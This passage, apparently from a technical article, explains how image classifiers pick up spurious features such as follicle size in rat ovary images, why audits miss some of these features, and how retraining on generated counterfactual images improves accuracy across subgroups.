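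Bender and colleagues document a related case. To test whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats, laboratories count the follicles in tissue images and sort them into "primordial" and "growing". The correct class depends on how the cells around the egg are arranged, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles, 459 large growing ones, 155 large primordial ones and 117 small growing ones. A rule based on size alone would classify 82% of the images correctly, but its average accuracy over the four groups would be 50%, because it would get every image in two of them wrong.

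The researchers noticed the link with follicle size while analysing the data. Counterfactual images then indicated that the trained classifier used size. When a program edited an image to change the predicted class, it changed the follicle's size but not the decisive cells. The classifier's average accuracy over the four groups was 65.9%.

### What audits miss

All of these audits found something, and people seldom publish audits that find nothing, so the published results can't be used to calculate how often audits miss features. Researchers discovered some misses only when a second method found the feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the padding until they clustered the heatmaps. An earlier search of ImageNet reported 630 spurious features, almost twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found with stricter criteria, but it missed the bird feeder, the graffiti and the eucalyptus.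 Researchers can calculate a miss rate by planting triggers, but only for the kinds of features they chose to plant.

### Repair with generated counterexamples

After an audit finds a spurious feature, researchers can retrain the classifier on images in which that feature no longer predicts the class. Bender and colleagues generate these images with a program that edits each training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, which can be a person or another program, then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, for example because a follicle has only grown larger, the classifier's new answer is a mistake, and the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. The classifier is retrained on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. The teacher needs to know what defines the class but doesn't need to know the spurious feature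 in advance.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups. In the first four tasks, the researchers made the link with the spurious feature very strong and used only 1,000 images.

| Class and spurious feature | Before repair | Best of five other methods | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile, copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
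| Blond hair, sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of follicle, size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterexamples gave the best result on four of the five tasks. The researchers point out that the other methods had the advantage of receiving correct labels for the four groups. But the new method also had extra information, because its teacher in most of the experiments was a second network trained on more data without the artificial link. That network had already learned the distinction that the first network was supposed to learn. Human teachers took part only in a test with the squares, where the link was weaker. Their judgments also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

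The gains also depend on the program that edits the images. The cancer classifier didn't improve with any of three other editing methods.
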